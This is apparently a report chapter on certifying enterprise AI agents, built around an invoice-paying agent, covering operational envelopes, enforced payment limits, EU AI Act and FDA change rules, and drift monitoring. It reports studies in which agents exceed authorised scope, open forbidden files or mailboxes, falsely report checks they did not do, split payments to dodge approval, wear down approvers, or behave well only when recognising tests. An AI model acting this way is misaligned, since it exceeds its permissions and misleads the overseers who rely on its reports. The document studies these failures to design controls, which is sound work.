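*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) gives a more specific definition of an agent's operational envelope, as a set of five elements.

| Element | What it specifies | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The actions the agent may take | Read email, edit the ledger, pay up to 5,000 euros |
| Domain scope | The subjects it may reason about | Supplier invoices, but not payroll |
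| Safety properties | Rules that must hold throughout every run | Never pay an unregistered account |
| Governance constraints | Laws and regulations that limit its decisions | Tax and bookkeeping law |
| Autonomy level | How much it may do without a person | Acts alone within its limits and asks when unsure |

There are four autonomy levels. At the lowest, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second, it proposes a plan and a person approves it. At the third, it carries out the work within its limits and asks for help when its confidence is low. At the highest, it works alone and reports afterwards. A run complies with the envelope only if every step does, so one forbidden payment in a thousand steps makes the whole run non-compliant.

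A "Trust Certificate" then records the envelope, the test scenarios, the results, the verdict and the date. A digital signature binds the certificate to one version of the agent's code, its language model and its ontology, a formal description of the industry's concepts and rules. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved for use. Between 80% and 95%, a person decides, and below 80% the system blocks the agent.

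This pass mark fits badly with the strict definition of compliance. An invoice agent could fail one scenario in twenty, each time by paying a stranger, and still be approved. The test suites in the paper's pilot study had only 30 scenarios each, and an agent that passed 29 would clear the 95% mark. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of its work, its true failure rate could be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The proposed test software also stops each scenario after 60 seconds by default, so the design seems to suit single decisions better than a month's work.

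The pilot tested ways of writing scenarios and did not certify any agent for use. A language model wrote 1,800 scenarios for American and Vietnamese companies in finance, insurance and healthcare, then judged how many of 125 legal requirements they covered. Coverage was 48.3% when the model received the structured ontology, 45% when it received passages of text from the ontology, 41% when it received only the agent's role and industry, and 33.1% when it received a set of invented users. The structured ontology's advantage was statistically significant only over the invented users.

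The framework requires 95% coverage. The researchers also planted 25 faults in the agents. Scenarios from the structured ontology exposed 40% of them, the lowest figure of the four, although the differences in fault detection were not significant. No agent reached the 95% pass mark. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, but the paper reports these unfavourable results in full.

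An agent can make errors while staying within its envelope. At a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers failed to match two names on a UN sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent was taking a permitted action in a permitted domain, so its permissions could not have prevented the error. A test revealed the error only because the scenarios included such names.

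### What happens to a guarantee outside its conditions

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) connects operating conditions to claims by giving each safeguard a contract, made up of an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the safeguard delivers its guarantee with some probability. If the assumption fails, the contract gives no assurance, although the agent may still behave well.

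They chain three such contracts together. The first safeguard checks the agent's plan against the user's wishes and the organisation's rules. The second checks that the current situation lies inside the certified conditions, and the third monitors the agent as it carries out the plan. Each guarantee supplies the assumption for the next safeguard. If the agent leaves the certified conditions, the second guarantee fails, so the third safeguard's assumption is no longer met.

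Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first guarantee holds, *p*₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and *p*₃ the probability that the third holds given both. The probability that the whole run is safe is then

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃.

If each guarantee holds 99% of the time, the result is about 97%. An assessor who knows only how often each guarantee holds on its own can add the three figures and subtract 2 to get a minimum, which here is also 97%. But if nobody checks the certified conditions, the second figure could be anything, and the minimum falls to zero however high the other two are.

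In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, one of which is closed for a clinical procedure. The second safeguard blocks the visit to the closed room. It also sets an "autonomy envelope", which consists of a level of autonomy, the permitted tools, and the longest run allowed before a checkpoint. The limit on run length is especially useful for long tasks. If the certifier tested the invoice agent only on month-long runs, the agent should stop after a month until someone has checked its work.

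Unlike the robot's corridor, an agent's ledger can retain errors made outside the certified conditions. Suppose the certificate covers invoices in English and German, but a Polish one gets through and the agent enters it wrongly. Even if every later invoice is in English, the agent is now working from a ledger with an error that no test included. The guarantee is not restored until someone has checked the ledger.

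Bensalem and colleagues claim that no design with fewer than three safeguards can work. This seems less convincing for office agents, because the third safeguard deals largely with physical movement. But the rule about failed assumptions applies to any number of safeguards. They acknowledge that the rule is brittle, and suggest contracts in which a small departure from the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. Such contracts require a way to measure the departure. Engineers can do that for speed or temperature, but according to the paper nobody has yet managed it for the meaning of language.

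### Certificates for autonomy and for single tasks

A certifier could also certify how much an agent involves people. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who signs off important actions, or an observer who can only switch the agent off. The invoice agent would be at the fourth level if an accountant had to approve payments above 5,000 euros.

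An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent does not exceed that level. An independent body would then test the agent. In one proposed test, the agent first works without help, and a person becomes steadily more involved until the agent completes enough of the tasks. The amount of help it needed indicates its level.

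This test can fail to distinguish restraint from inability. An invoice agent that waits for approval will not finish alone, so the test correctly places it below the top level. But an agent that cannot read faded invoices also needs help, and it may pay the ones it can read without asking anyone. The certifier would have to check separately that the agent stops when it should. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is what an agent's tools enable it to do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision and do little damage. An autonomy certificate for the invoice agent therefore has limited use without a list of its permissions.

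*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes certificates that cover particular tasks, so a certificate for comparing products would not authorise the agent to buy them. The paper is mainly about who decides whether a user may let an agent work inside an online account. Under the proposal, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is a machine, but could refuse agents that are uncertified or break the rules. A bank that had to admit every certified invoice agent would have a strong interest in how narrowly the certificate described the task.

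### Whether agents keep to their assigned work

All of these proposals would be easier to apply if an agent could recognise work outside its operating conditions and decline it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this ability by giving each language model written instructions for 21 roles, such as bank assistant or medical scheduler. The instructions stated what the model should and should not answer. Each model then received more than 220,000 questions in English, Chinese and Hindi.

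Some questions belonged to the role. Others were plainly off-topic, such as factual questions from school and university subjects. The researchers also had a language model disguise the off-topic questions as part of the job. An invoice agent might be told, for instance, that it needs the boiling point of ethanol to classify a delivery. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of on-topic questions accepted (*A*) and the average share of off-topic questions refused (*R*):

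2*AR* / (*A* + *R*).

A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero, as does one that answers everything. These are some of the results in English.

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
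| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Answering one disguised question made the models much more likely to answer later ones. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% once it had answered one. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 93% to 29%. This drop may matter more than the average score for an agent that works for a month without a fresh start.

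Adding a reminder after each question to go back to the instructions raised Llama-3.3's score to 95, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, refuse so many legitimate questions that its score fell.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published OffTopicEval scores for the leading models of late 2026. Newer tests are closer to an agent's work because they measure whether it takes actions outside its scope. *AcademiClaw* (2026) scored agents on whether they stayed in their assigned folder. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored about 84 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 71, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32, mostly because it opened files outside that folder.

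*ScopeBench* (2026) had eight models look for security flaws in computer systems, with some systems off limits. When the models could reach the goal only by breaking this restriction, they did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Models with very similar abilities differed considerably in how often they broke it, so a certifier cannot infer from a model's capability whether it will stay within its limits.

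Agents can exceed their authority without being tricked into it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has everything it needs to draft a follow-up email, but searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Highly capable models went beyond their authorised data, tools, objective or time at rates of 43% to 61%. On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded within these limits, which suggests that the limits rarely made the work impossible.

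Some of these tests tempt the agent, so their violation rates do not predict how often the invoice agent would exceed its scope in an ordinary month. But the rates are high enough that a certifier should not rely on written instructions to keep it within scope. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) suggests a more promising approach, which is to leave forbidden actions off the list of actions an agent can choose from. In its experiments, agents took a forbidden action only if it was on that list.

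### Why the conditions of language-driven work are hard to list

The main objection to operating conditions for a general-purpose agent is that nobody can list them all. An accounts department's emails can contain anything a person might write. Thirty yes-or-no facts about an invoice allow more than a billion combinations, even before considering the order in which invoices arrive.

This is also why companies want agents. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends agents for open-ended work in which people cannot list the inputs and tasks in advance and fixed rules become unmanageable. An accounts department that could list every situation and the right response could use an ordinary program instead. So a certificate that listed every operating condition would mainly cover work that doesn't need an agent.

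Even with a good list of operating conditions, someone has to detect when the agent has left them. If the certificate excludes disputed deliveries, someone has to read the emails to find out whether a delivery is in dispute, and during an unsupervised month the only reader is the agent or another language model. A car's rain sensor can work well even if the car steers badly in the rain, but an agent that misreads a supplier's complaint will both mishandle the invoice and fail to notice that it has left its certified conditions, so detection is likely to fail when the buyer most needs it.

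If four deliveries a month are in dispute and the agent recognises each dispute with 90% probability, independently of the others, it will miss at least one in 34% of months. Under the assume-guarantee rule, the certificate's monthly claim would not apply in those months, and nobody would know which months they were.

Methods for defining operating conditions in other fields do not transfer easily to general-purpose agents. The ODD that Christensen and colleagues derive from flight data depends on the distance between numerical conditions, such as speeds and altitudes. A forged invoice may differ from a genuine one by a single digit in the account number, so most measures of text similarity would place it well within the range of familiar inputs.

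*World Models in Pieces* (2026) instead tries to certify only the parts of an environment that an agent has mastered. It proves that an agent's performance on suitable goals can show how accurately it predicts the results of particular actions, and that its behaviour cannot provide the same assurance about the other parts. This supports certifying a general agent piece by piece. But the proof assumes that the environment consists of distinct states with known actions between them, and many workplaces, such as an accounts department, are not already divided that way.

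The objection seems right about conditions that depend on meaning. A certificate is still possible, but it should exclude only cases that a program or a person can reliably detect, such as an invoice in Swiss francs. Disputed deliveries should be included in the test months instead, so that the agent's mistakes with them count towards its error rate.

### Limits enforced outside the model

The certifier can also limit the agent's actions regardless of the situation. For example, the banking software can block payments to strangers, even though nobody can list every email that might persuade the invoice agent to make one.

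Enforcement has to come from outside the language model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in an agent's instructions "Pretty Please". They can guide the agent, but nothing ensures that it follows them. With outside enforcement, the agent sends a payment request to a separate program, which compares the amount with the limit, looks up the account in the supplier register and adds the payment to the month's total. The program does not read the agent's reasons for the payment, so the agent cannot use them to change the result. It then passes the request to the bank or holds it for the accountant.

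*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes the resulting guarantee as a set of permitted actions. In its experiments, two small language models running behind such controls each faced 156 attacks. Two attacks succeeded against one model and 12 against the other. All 14 occurred in the same task, where the attacker made the model falsify content it was allowed to write. The controls determined which kind of attack could succeed, but the success rate depended on the model. A certificate could therefore list the permitted actions without giving an error rate for the model.

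A general-purpose agent needs different permissions for different tasks. In *Trident* (2026), an administrator sets an outer policy for all tasks, which in the paper's example caps payments at $5,000 and allows them only to suppliers on file. For each new task, a language model writes a narrower policy from the user's request, so an agent told to pay one caterer might be unable to pay anyone else. Neither the user nor the agent can exceed the outer policy. *Sapien* (2026) also enforces a policy for agents that handle many kinds of everyday tasks. A certifier should base its claim on the outer policy, since the model that writes the narrower one might misread the request.

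Millstone, Akidau and Pekker (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, apply the same principle to data. The data's owner sets the maximum access. They prove, under stated conditions, that rules for a particular agent can reduce this access but not widen it. Their evaluation did not cover limits on totals, limits over time, or lasting human approvals, the controls that matter most for a month of payments.

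### What the limits secure

Suppose the invoice agent's office normally pays suppliers about 80,000 euros a month, and the banking software enforces three limits: 5,000 euros per payment, 100,000 euros per month, and payments only to registered accounts. If the software works correctly, the agent cannot lose more than 100,000 euros through payments in a month.

These statements hold whether the agent is working normally, has misunderstood its task or is obeying a fraudster. They also don't require impossibly long tests, such as the 300,000 agent-months needed to support a claim that the agent will almost never empty the account. If the company keeps more than 100,000 euros in the account, the monthly limit prevents this, and an inspector can check the limit in an afternoon or two without running the agent.

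The inspector must also look for ways around the software. An agent that can edit the supplier register can add a stranger and then pay them. An agent that reads the department's email might find a password-reset message for the bank's website, or a colleague's company card number. Whether the limit holds depends on access arrangements across the whole office, so an inspector who checks only the payment program could miss the easiest way around it.

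### What the limits leave open

A payment of 4,900 euros to a registered supplier for goods that never arrived would pass every check, as would a payment of one supplier's bill to another registered supplier. If the accountant has to approve payments above 5,000 euros, the agent might split a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments below that limit. The company can add a rule that allows only one payment per invoice number, but the agent may enter those numbers itself.

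*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can be wrong even if it works the same way every time. It recommends having independent people write test scenarios and using mutation tests, in which testers deliberately damage a rule to see whether their checks detect the damage. An inspector could remove the monthly limit in a test copy of the software and see whether any check fails. If none does, the checks would not detect a missing limit in the real software either.

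Some useful rules still depend on a judgement about meaning. For example, the software could hold every payment for a disputed delivery, but only if it had a way to identify which deliveries are in dispute. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows "certified" to mean either that the software enforces a rule exactly, taking such judgements as given, or that a risk stays below a limit under stated statistical assumptions. The paper explicitly says that the term does not mean safety in every sense. A certificate for the payment rule would have to give the error rate of whatever identifies the disputed deliveries.

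*Permitted but Unauthorized* found that enforcement outside the model prevented the harm from forbidden actions, but agents could still misreport their own state without doing anything forbidden. The invoice agent could falsely tell the accountant that it had checked a delivery note, and the accountant might then approve a 20,000-euro payment.

Tighter limits also create more approval requests. If the software holds 60 payments a month for approval, the accountant may start approving them without looking. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends a fixed budget for approval requests, so that an agent cannot wear the approver down. The company then has to set the other limits loosely enough for ordinary work to fit within that budget, which allows larger mistakes.

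External limits therefore reduce the damage from a failure much more than they reduce how often failures happen. The certificate needs a separate claim about how often the agent gets its permitted work wrong, and only tests or records of real work can support that claim.

### A one-page certificate for the invoice agent

Technical proposals already include some of the fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes registering each agent's owner, tools, memory stores, approval thresholds and right to create other agents. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agent payments, puts an expiry date and the largest amount an agent may spend on its own into a digital certificate. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds the model version and a digital fingerprint of the agent's tools.

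The certificate below and its test results are invented. The issuer is a product certifier, because the supplier wants a claim that holds for several months and in more than one office.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Invoice agent 4.2, with the language model, instructions and tool list identified by the attached fingerprints |
| Certified task | Match supplier invoices in English or German with purchase orders, record them in the ledger and pay them in euros, up to 200 a month |
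| Tools | Read one mailbox; read and edit the ledger; request payments through one function. No web access, no other agents, no changes to the supplier register |
| Limits enforced by the banking software | 5,000 euros per payment; 100,000 euros per month; registered accounts only |
| Maximum run length | One calendar month, after which the accountant checks the ledger and clears the agent's saved notes |
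| Oversight | The accountant approves every change of bank details and every payment above 5,000 euros, and checks 20 randomly chosen payments a week |
| Claim 1: limits | The agent cannot exceed the payment limits. Basis: inspection of the software and access rights, and 500 blocked attempts to get round them |
| Claim 2: error rate | 1 of 300 different simulated months ended with a wrong payment or an incorrect ledger: 0.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 1.8% |
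| Test conditions | Full-month runs based on records from 20 offices, including disputed deliveries, missing orders and forged emails |
| Exclusions | Other currencies and languages, credit notes, and offices where the agent receives messages from other agents. No claim about kinds of fraud absent from the tests, or about the truth of the agent's reports |
| Expiry | Six months after issue, or earlier if a listed item changes |

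Readers should be cautious about the two claims for different reasons. The first depends on ordinary software and on the company's control of passwords, and testing the agent adds almost no support for it. The second depends on how well 300 simulated months represent the buyer's office. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if the agent had recognised every simulated month as a test.

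If months are independent and the true error rate is 0.3% a month, the agent has about a 4% chance of at least one bad month in a year. If the true rate is at the top of the interval, the chance is about 20%. A bad month could cost up to 100,000 euros, though no single wrong payment could cost more than 5,000. A department that finds 20% too high can ask for more test months or keep a clerk on the larger payments.

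The certificate also contains conditions that only the buyer can meet. Software cannot detect whether the accountant reads the weekly sample of 20 payments or just ticks them off. If the agent misdirects one of 50 payments in a week, the accountant has a 40% chance of finding it by checking the sample carefully and no chance by ticking it off. The certifier could ask customers for the records of these checks, or put a few deliberately wrong payments into the samples and count how many the accountant marks as wrong.

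Software could enforce other conditions automatically. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, an agent gets access only while the fingerprint of its current tools matches the one in its certificate. The banking software could check its own settings in the same way and refuse the agent's requests if someone has raised the payment limit to 50,000 euros. To use the agent with the higher limit, the customer would have to switch off the certificate check, and would then know that the certificate no longer applied.

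## When does a change end a certificate's validity?

The one-page certificate for the invoice agent expires after six months, or earlier if a listed item changes. The certificate holder (here, the agent's supplier) controls only some of the items, so noticing a change is harder than listing them.

| What can change | Who controls it | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The model's provider, unless the supplier runs its own copy | The version name and whatever the provider announces |
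| Instructions | The supplier, and any customer who can add to them | Its own edits |
| Tools | The supplier chooses them, but banks and software companies run many of them | Which tools the agent can call, but not always how they work |
| Permissions | The customer | Only what the customer's software reports |
| Stored notes | The agent writes them as it works | Everything if the supplier hosts them, otherwise little or nothing |
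| Users | The customer | Usually nothing |
| Surrounding systems | The customer, its bank and other vendors | Little, until something goes wrong |

The language model matters most and can be the hardest to check. A supplier that rents a model from a provider over the internet cannot inspect it. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed until the provider retires them, but a general product name may refer to a different model from one day to the next. A digital fingerprint of a rented model is only as reliable as the version name the provider reports.

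EU law does little to close this gap. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) finds that the Act largely does not cover how companies that supply parts of an AI system should tell one another about changes. A customer that modifies a high-risk system has no clear duty to inform the original provider, and it is unclear whether the provider has to look out for such changes. In its contract with the model's provider, the supplier of the invoice agent can ask for advance notice of changes and access to the old version while it tests the new one.

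A change elsewhere can also affect a system that nobody has touched. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that connects AI systems from several vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, another uses the score to advise on anaesthetics, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system on a newer group of patients, the scores may become more accurate for elderly people. But the other two systems then receive scores unlike those they were tested on, and the ward alarm may get worse. The invoice agent could have the same problem if the accounts department updated its scanning software and dates came out in a different format.

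### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The invoice agent's certificate comes from a private scheme, so the scheme's rules determine which changes end it. For high-risk systems such as the hiring agent, the test is in Article 3(23) of the AI Act. A change made after the system goes on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and has to arrange the assessment.

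Schnurr applies the test to a retailer whose AI system ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
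- It retrains the system on the past twelve months of applications, which slightly changes the results for some demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings screen.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model, and accuracy changes significantly.

In these cases, whether a certificate stays valid depends largely on what the initial assessment covered. A provider that tests its system for many kinds of job spends more at the start but has more freedom to change it later. Simply writing that "the model may change" does not give the provider the same freedom, because a planned change must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

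For systems that continue to learn after sale, the European Commission's *Article 43* states in paragraph 4 that changes the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation "shall not constitute a substantial modification". The definition of that term in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes, so a provider could presumably also plan a model replacement for a system that does not learn after sale.

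Small updates can add up to a substantial change even if none of them looks substantial. If each of ten updates raised the share of qualified applicants that the hiring agent rejects by 0.3 percentage points, the share would double from 3% to 6%. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reviewing whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, while leaving routine updates alone. Companies that update often would welcome the lenient treatment of routine updates, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported the series in which the paper appeared. The periodic review still seems necessary, because a provider could otherwise make almost any change through a series of small enough updates.

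In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that they include examples of changes that count as substantial and changes that don't, as EU guidance on medical software does. The guidelines could also clarify whether trying out a new version on randomly chosen users of a live product counts as testing or as putting a modified system into use.

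### Certificate duration and monitoring after sale

Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, and the body can extend it by up to the same period after a reassessment. A supplier that replaced its language model every four months would do so twelve times in four years, so the expiry date offers little protection against changes to an agent.

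The notified body has duties before the certificate expires. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and about any such change it discovers later. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct this by a deadline, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

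None of this applies to the hiring agent, because its provider assesses it without a notified body. The provider's declaration has no expiry date, and the provider itself judges whether a change is substantial.

The hiring agent's provider must monitor the agent after sale. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to evaluate whether it still complies. The analysis must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Customers must also monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider of risks they find.

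The Act does not set a minimum sample size or specify how large a decline should prompt action. The hiring agent's most important error is rejecting a qualified applicant, which the company rarely finds out about. The monitoring plan would therefore need people to reread a random sample of the rejected applications.

### Planned changes to US medical devices

US regulators have a more detailed procedure for agreeing on changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes changes that would normally need a new application to the FDA. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025), keeps the three-part plan from the December 2024 version. The procedure below follows the December 2024 version. The example is an invented plan to make retinal screening software work with a second camera.

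1. The manufacturer describes a limited number of specific changes. It states whether software or people will make them, whether every device will receive them, and how often. Here, the only change is to accept images from one named camera.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update will reach users. The test images must be separate from those used in training.
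3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The new camera might, for instance, produce darker images of some patients' eyes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. If it authorises both, its letter identifies the plan by title and version.
5. When the manufacturer is ready to make a change, it checks that the plan includes the change and then follows the protocol. It tests the modified device against both the original and the most recent version.
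6. If the device passes, the manufacturer releases the update without a new application, records it, updates the labelling and monitors the results. If the device misses a pass mark because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update.
7. If a change is outside the plan, the manufacturer has to determine whether it needs a new application. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, it usually needs one.

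Comparing each update with the original version, as in step 5, prevents a slow decline. If a manufacturer compared each update only with its predecessor, it could release ten updates that were each slightly worse than the last.

The plan cannot change the device's intended use and generally should not change its indications, though the FDA may accept an additional piece of equipment. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally.

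Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). The public summaries of 72% of the plans included all the recommended elements the researchers looked for. The researchers could not identify what kept manufacturers from using the plans.

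An agent's supplier would find the first step difficult because it cannot describe in detail how a language model that does not yet exist will behave, although it can write the tests for that model in advance. Replacing the model can affect everything the agent does, whereas adding a second camera affects mainly the images. A plan for the invoice agent could still specify the tests, the pass mark and the people who must approve the update, and forbid changing the tools or payment limits at the same time.

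### When adaptation becomes a substantial modification

An agent can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues interpret Article 3(23) to mean that choosing among documented tools, looking up stored documents or using information from the same session is not a substantial modification if the initial assessment covered it. They say that learning from its work by updating its model's parameters may be a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test this.

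They consider behavioural drift the hardest case. It could lead the hiring agent to favour candidates from one former employer. It also includes agents extending their work beyond the documented uses or finding ways around human oversight.

A legal test designed for separate updates is hard to apply to drift. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, treats a software change as substantial if three conditions are met: the change alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the risk assessment did not anticipate; it changes the hazard or raises the risk; and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues object that drift has no clear starting date, and that nobody supplies the product again when an installed agent changes.

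The AI Act removes part of this difficulty. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system is not supplied again and the current customer just keeps using it. The provider still has to establish whether the agent has changed and whether the change affects compliance.

Ordinary variation can hide a considerable change. Suppose the hiring agent rejected 3% of qualified applicants when the provider assessed it. In a later round with 200 qualified applicants, it rejects ten, or 5%. An agent that had not changed would reject ten or more in about 8% of such rounds, so this result alone doesn't prove drift. The provider would need about 780 qualified applicants to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 200 per six-week round, that would take nearly six months, and people would have to identify every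 qualified applicant the agent had rejected.

Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to be able to replay an agent's earlier states. The provider could give the same 200 applications to two copies of the hiring agent, one with its memory from the day of the assessment and one with its current memory. Running each copy several times would show how much the results vary by chance. If the copy with the current memory consistently rejected more qualified applicants, the provider would have good evidence that the memory had caused the change.

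Replay cannot show whether the change affects compliance. Nannini and colleagues recommend a written procedure for deciding this, and the provider could make the decision easier by setting a limit in the original documentation. For example, the provider could state that the memory may raise the rejection rate to at most 4%, and test the agent at that level. Drift up to the limit would then be a foreseen change, and drift beyond it would require a decision about reassessment.

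### Four ways to keep a certificate current

A certification scheme can use any of four methods to deal with changes, and they miss different things.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry, then a full reassessment | Any change that the assessment can reveal, however it came about | Everything until the certificate expires |
| Re-testing after listed events | The effects of announced model updates, new tools and changed permissions | Unannounced changes, the gradual build-up of notes, and events not on the list |
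| Periodic surveillance | Unannounced changes that are still present and large enough for the sample to reveal | Faults that come and go between checks, and small rises in the error rate |
| Continuous monitoring with suspension | Sudden changes in whatever the software records | Errors that look like normal work, and harm done before the alarm |

Periodic surveillance can easily use too small a sample to detect a change. Suppose an unannounced update raises the share of months in which the invoice agent fails from 0.3% to 3%. A certifier that runs 30 simulated months every quarter has a 60% chance of seeing at least one failure at the next check. One failure is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged agent would fail at least once in about 9% of such checks.

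Continuous monitoring detects errors much better if the supplier combines the results from many customers. Suppose an update raises the rate of wrong payments to one in a thousand. An accountant who checks 20 random payments a week has only a 2% chance of finding a wrong one that week. If accountants at 500 offices do the same and send their results to the supplier, they check 10,000 payments a week and should find about ten wrong ones. The supplier can then warn every customer, including those that have found nothing. But drift in one office's stored notes would not show up in the combined figures.

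The combined results have to come from independent checks like these, since an agent can misreport its own work.

Suspension needs its own rules, because the agent may be halfway through correcting the ledger. Letting it finish or undo the current correction, and then only propose payments for a clerk to make, would be safer than blocking it at once. False alarms can also suspend a sound agent. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, this would happen at least once in about 41% of years, and a department that has been through it may ask the supplier to make the monitor less sensitive.

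For the invoice agent, the best combination seems to be a full re-test after every announced model change, continuous monitoring across all customers, and the six-month expiry date. The expiry date catches changes that the other two miss, though possibly months late.

### A new model for the invoice agent

Suppose the supplier releases version 4.3 of the invoice agent, which differs from version 4.2 only in its language model. The supplier would like to keep as many of the old test results as possible. Schnurr explains that the Blue Guide does not require a provider to repeat tests of aspects that a modification does not affect. A private certifier could adopt the same principle, but would have to ask the supplier to show that an aspect is unaffected.

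The argument is strong for the inspection of the payment limits, because the banking software checks each payment against the limits in the same way whichever model requests it. The certifier can keep the inspection result after confirming that nobody has changed the software, its settings or the agent's access rights.

The results of the 500 blocked attempts to get round the limits still apply if testers sent the requests directly to the banking software. If the old model searched for a way round, the certifier should repeat the attempts with the new model, which may be better at finding a route that the inspection missed, such as a password-reset message in the mailbox.

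The error rate of one bad month in 300 cannot carry over to a new model, because the model reads the emails, matches the orders and writes the ledger entries. This is true even if the new model scores better on public benchmarks, since it might handle the month the old one got wrong and fail in three others.

The certifier can still reuse the 300 prepared months and their answer keys, which were expensive to make, so a complete re-test costs much less than the original. But if the supplier learns which months its agent failed and adjusts the next version to pass them, the results will gradually become too favourable. The certifier should keep the months secret and replace some of them each time, perhaps 60. If the agent does clearly worse on the new months than on the old ones, the supplier may have tuned it to the test.

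The supplier might propose running only 60 months in total to save time. Even with no failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate would extend to 6.0%, compared with 1.8% on the old certificate. The certifier could accept this for a temporary certificate that lasts until the remaining runs are complete and has tighter conditions, such as requiring the accountant to approve every payment above 1,000 euros.

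Changing the model also weakens the evidence about the accountant's checks. Suppose the accountant found nine out of ten deliberately wrong payments while working with version 4.2. The same accountant may find fewer with version 4.3 if it explains its payments more persuasively or makes mistakes that are harder to recognise. The certifier should repeat the test with wrong payments and explanations produced by version 4.3.

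The supplier should install the update at the end of a month, after the accountant has checked the ledger and cleared the agent's notes. If the model's provider switches models on the fifteenth without notice, the new model will continue from the old model's notes and half-finished ledger. Neither the old test results nor the new ones would cover that month, because none of the tests switched models partway through a month. Only the evidence for the payment limits would still apply.

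## Can evidence other than testing support a wider claim?

The invoice agent's certificate contains two narrow claims, one about payment limits and one about an error rate in simulated months. A company that plans to leave the agent alone for a month wants to know whether doing so is safe enough, which is a wider question. The two claims do not settle it, because the agent might cause a harm that nobody listed, the accountant might stop checking, or the agent might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

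### Safety cases

The new UN rules already require a safety case for automated driving. A safety case is an argument that divides a wide claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the wide one.

For the invoice agent, the wide claim might be "Version 4.2 is safe enough to handle this company's invoices alone for a month." The argument for it might be that the company can survive the largest possible loss from payments, that bad months are rare, that the accountant would find the damage before the next month began, and that the agent cannot do any other serious harm.

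| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
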